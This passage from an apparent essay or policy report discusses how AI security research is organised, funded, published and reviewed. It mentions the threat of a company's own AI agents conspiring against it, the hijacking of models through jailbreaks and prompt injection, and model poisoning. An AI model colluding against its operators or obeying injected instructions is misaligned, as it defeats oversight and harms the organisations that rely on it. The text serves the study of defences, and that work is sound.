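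The Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for US computing researchers, told CAISI that securing agents is in many ways "fundamentally different" from past cybersecurity. Buck Shlegeris gave a talk in Las Vegas on the possibility that a company's own AI agents conspire against it. He thinks this problem differs structurally from today's main security problems. Security teams are familiar with disloyal employees, but a company may run thousands of copies of the same agent.

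Each side is right about some of the flaws. Security engineers can fix a bug in a harness without a new discipline, but the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data in a model is a new problem. The dispute is also partly about who should review papers and grants, and here each community has skills the other lacks. Security researchers are used to asking what an attacker will do after learning how a defence works, while machine-learning researchers are more likely to notice that a defence scores well only because the model has started to refuse legitimate requests.

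A separate field would, at least eventually, have reviewers trained in both subjects. This could help with funding, because the white paper cites evidence that proposals succeed less often the further they reach across disciplines, and that this disadvantage shrinks where assessors aren't organised by discipline. But a new field would also create new boundaries between disciplines. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate* (2024) notes that a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems, announced in 2023, excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", so safety researchers who wanted to study deliberate attacks had to apply elsewhere. AI Forge now funds resistance to attack alongside interpretability and control, which seems more sensible. Joint workshops and mixed review panels would bring most of the benefits of a separate field much sooner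 than new departments could.

### Why attacks outnumber lasting defences

Researchers were attacking machine-learning systems long before LLM applications existed. From about 2013, they showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a program misidentify a picture. Others proposed defences, but many failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found much the same with published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Sceptics can reasonably question whether another decade of papers would achieve much.

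Part of the explanation is that an attack paper only has to show that an attack worked once, which remains true, while a defence paper makes a claim about attacks that nobody has tried yet. The inventors of a new defence are best placed to attack it, but they have the least to gain from succeeding. The choice of problem also played a part. Tiny changes to pictures are easy to define and measure, and for some methods researchers can even prove that no change below a given size will alter the answer. But a real attacker needn't keep the change small, and nobody has an equally natural measure of size for the instructions in an email.

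Defenders of the field reply that finding a broken defence is useful, because a company relying on it would be worse off not knowing. Models have also become harder to hijack, as the contests show, presumably in part because developers trained them on attacks that researchers found. The approach that looks most durable, limiting what a hijacked model can access, comes largely from conventional computer security, which is another reason not to separate the fields too strictly.

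The number of broken defences is a poor measure of the field's value, but the complaint about incentives is fair. A research community could pay an independent team to attack each promising defence before publication, with a fixed budget and full knowledge of how it works, and to repeat the attack every year. The defence's inventors would get credit for each year it survived, and the attackers would get paid whether or not they broke it. AI Forge's final demonstration comes closest, but the people who built the defence run it, rather than someone trying to break it. The published plans of the Council and LASR include nothing similar.

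### Publishing attacks or holding them back

Researchers normally publish enough for others to repeat their work, which for an attack on a model means publishing the attack. Supporters of openness say that nobody can check a claimed success rate otherwise, that small companies need the examples to test their own products, and that criminals will find many of the attacks anyway. Critics object that a published attack, or a slight variation, may work for years and on several companies' models.

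The OECD.AI article calls for channels that allow "both transparency and the secure handling of sensitive information" but doesn't explain how to combine them. AI Forge has the same problem in practice. It expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone copy and adapt the work. Such licences suit a new defence well, but GovSignals' answers to applicants don't cover what happens if the result is a program that writes working prompt injections.

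A fixed rule seems unnecessary, because the parts of a study carry different risks. Researchers can nearly always publish the scenarios, the scoring software, the success rates and a general description of the method. They could give the exact attack texts to reviewers and to researchers at known institutions, and release them later if tests show that the attacks no longer work on current models. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena already divides its data roughly this way. University teams would need access to the withheld attacks. Otherwise they would have to collect their own for every study, and nobody could compare the results.

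### Money from the companies under study

Companies can influence this research indirectly by sponsoring organisations, employing the people who run them and helping to choose the questions. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* says that eight frontier AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the military and intelligence services helped to define its research challenges. It makes sense to consult the companies because they know where their models fail, but a developer has little reason to propose a comparison of how long each vendor's filters last. The companies' influence is greater if they also help to select the projects.

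The bias could also run against the models. OWASP's new sponsors, F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, sell security products, and companies like them benefit when AI applications look dangerous. The project's directory of AI security products covers the market in which its sponsors compete. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, is also chief AI officer of the security company Exabeam. These ties don't show that the rankings are wrong, and the comparison with incident data lets outsiders check the rankings to the extent that they can see the data.

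The usual reply is that company money and staff allow research that couldn't otherwise be done. The poisoning study supports this, since Anthropic helped to produce a result that was bad news for all developers of large models, including itself. It's less reassuring about studies that would embarrass only one company. Pooling the money, as the AI Safety Fund does, prevents any single donor from controlling it, but four of that fund's donors are developers with similar interests. Governments and foundations could therefore pay for comparisons between vendors and tests of vendors' claims, while companies paid for tools, computing and shared data. Researchers would still have to disclose their employers and sponsors.

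Public funders also have their own priorities. LASR serves British security and commerce, and AI Forge serves US national security. Neither is likely to produce much research on, for example, a cheap assistant used mainly in languages other than English. A respondent at an international organisation told the Paris Peace Forum that existing benchmarks systematically under-measure risks outside English-speaking and richer countries.

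### Too many overlapping bodies

When the UK announced LASR, Wood remarked in *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* that the government's existing AI safety institute seemed to cover much of the same ground. Several other initiatives could also be said to overlap. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* invites AI developers, regulators and academics to join as founders, benefactors and research collaborators, and the Agentic Research Council similarly wants to unite industry, government and universities.

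The bodies also draw on the same people. A presentation by Sotiropoulos lists Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Hyrum Anderson and Microsoft's Peter Bryan among the experts behind OWASP's agentic work, and all three spoke at the National Academies workshop. Ads Dawson, the founding technical lead of OWASP's first LLM list, spoke there too. This overlap keeps the organisations informed about one another without a formal agreement. But several apparently independent lists of priorities may draw heavily on the same few experts, and each new council takes up more of their time.

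The main argument for having several bodies is that any one of them may fail. A fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, but its grantees abruptly lost their support when the exchange collapsed in 2022. The Hewlett Foundation's earlier cybersecurity programme ended as planned in 2023 after spending $160 million, and practitioners soon noticed its absence. This argument applies much more to funders, who can rescue a project that has lost its grant, than to committees that write agendas.

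Knowing who is working on what would help more. A public register could list each open question, the team studying it, the funder and the expected date of results. It could also include studies that found nothing. A university team planning the filter study could then check whether someone had already started, and a funder could see which questions nobody had taken up. The public list of topics that the Agentic Research Council promised could grow into such a register at little cost if the other bodies agreed to use it.
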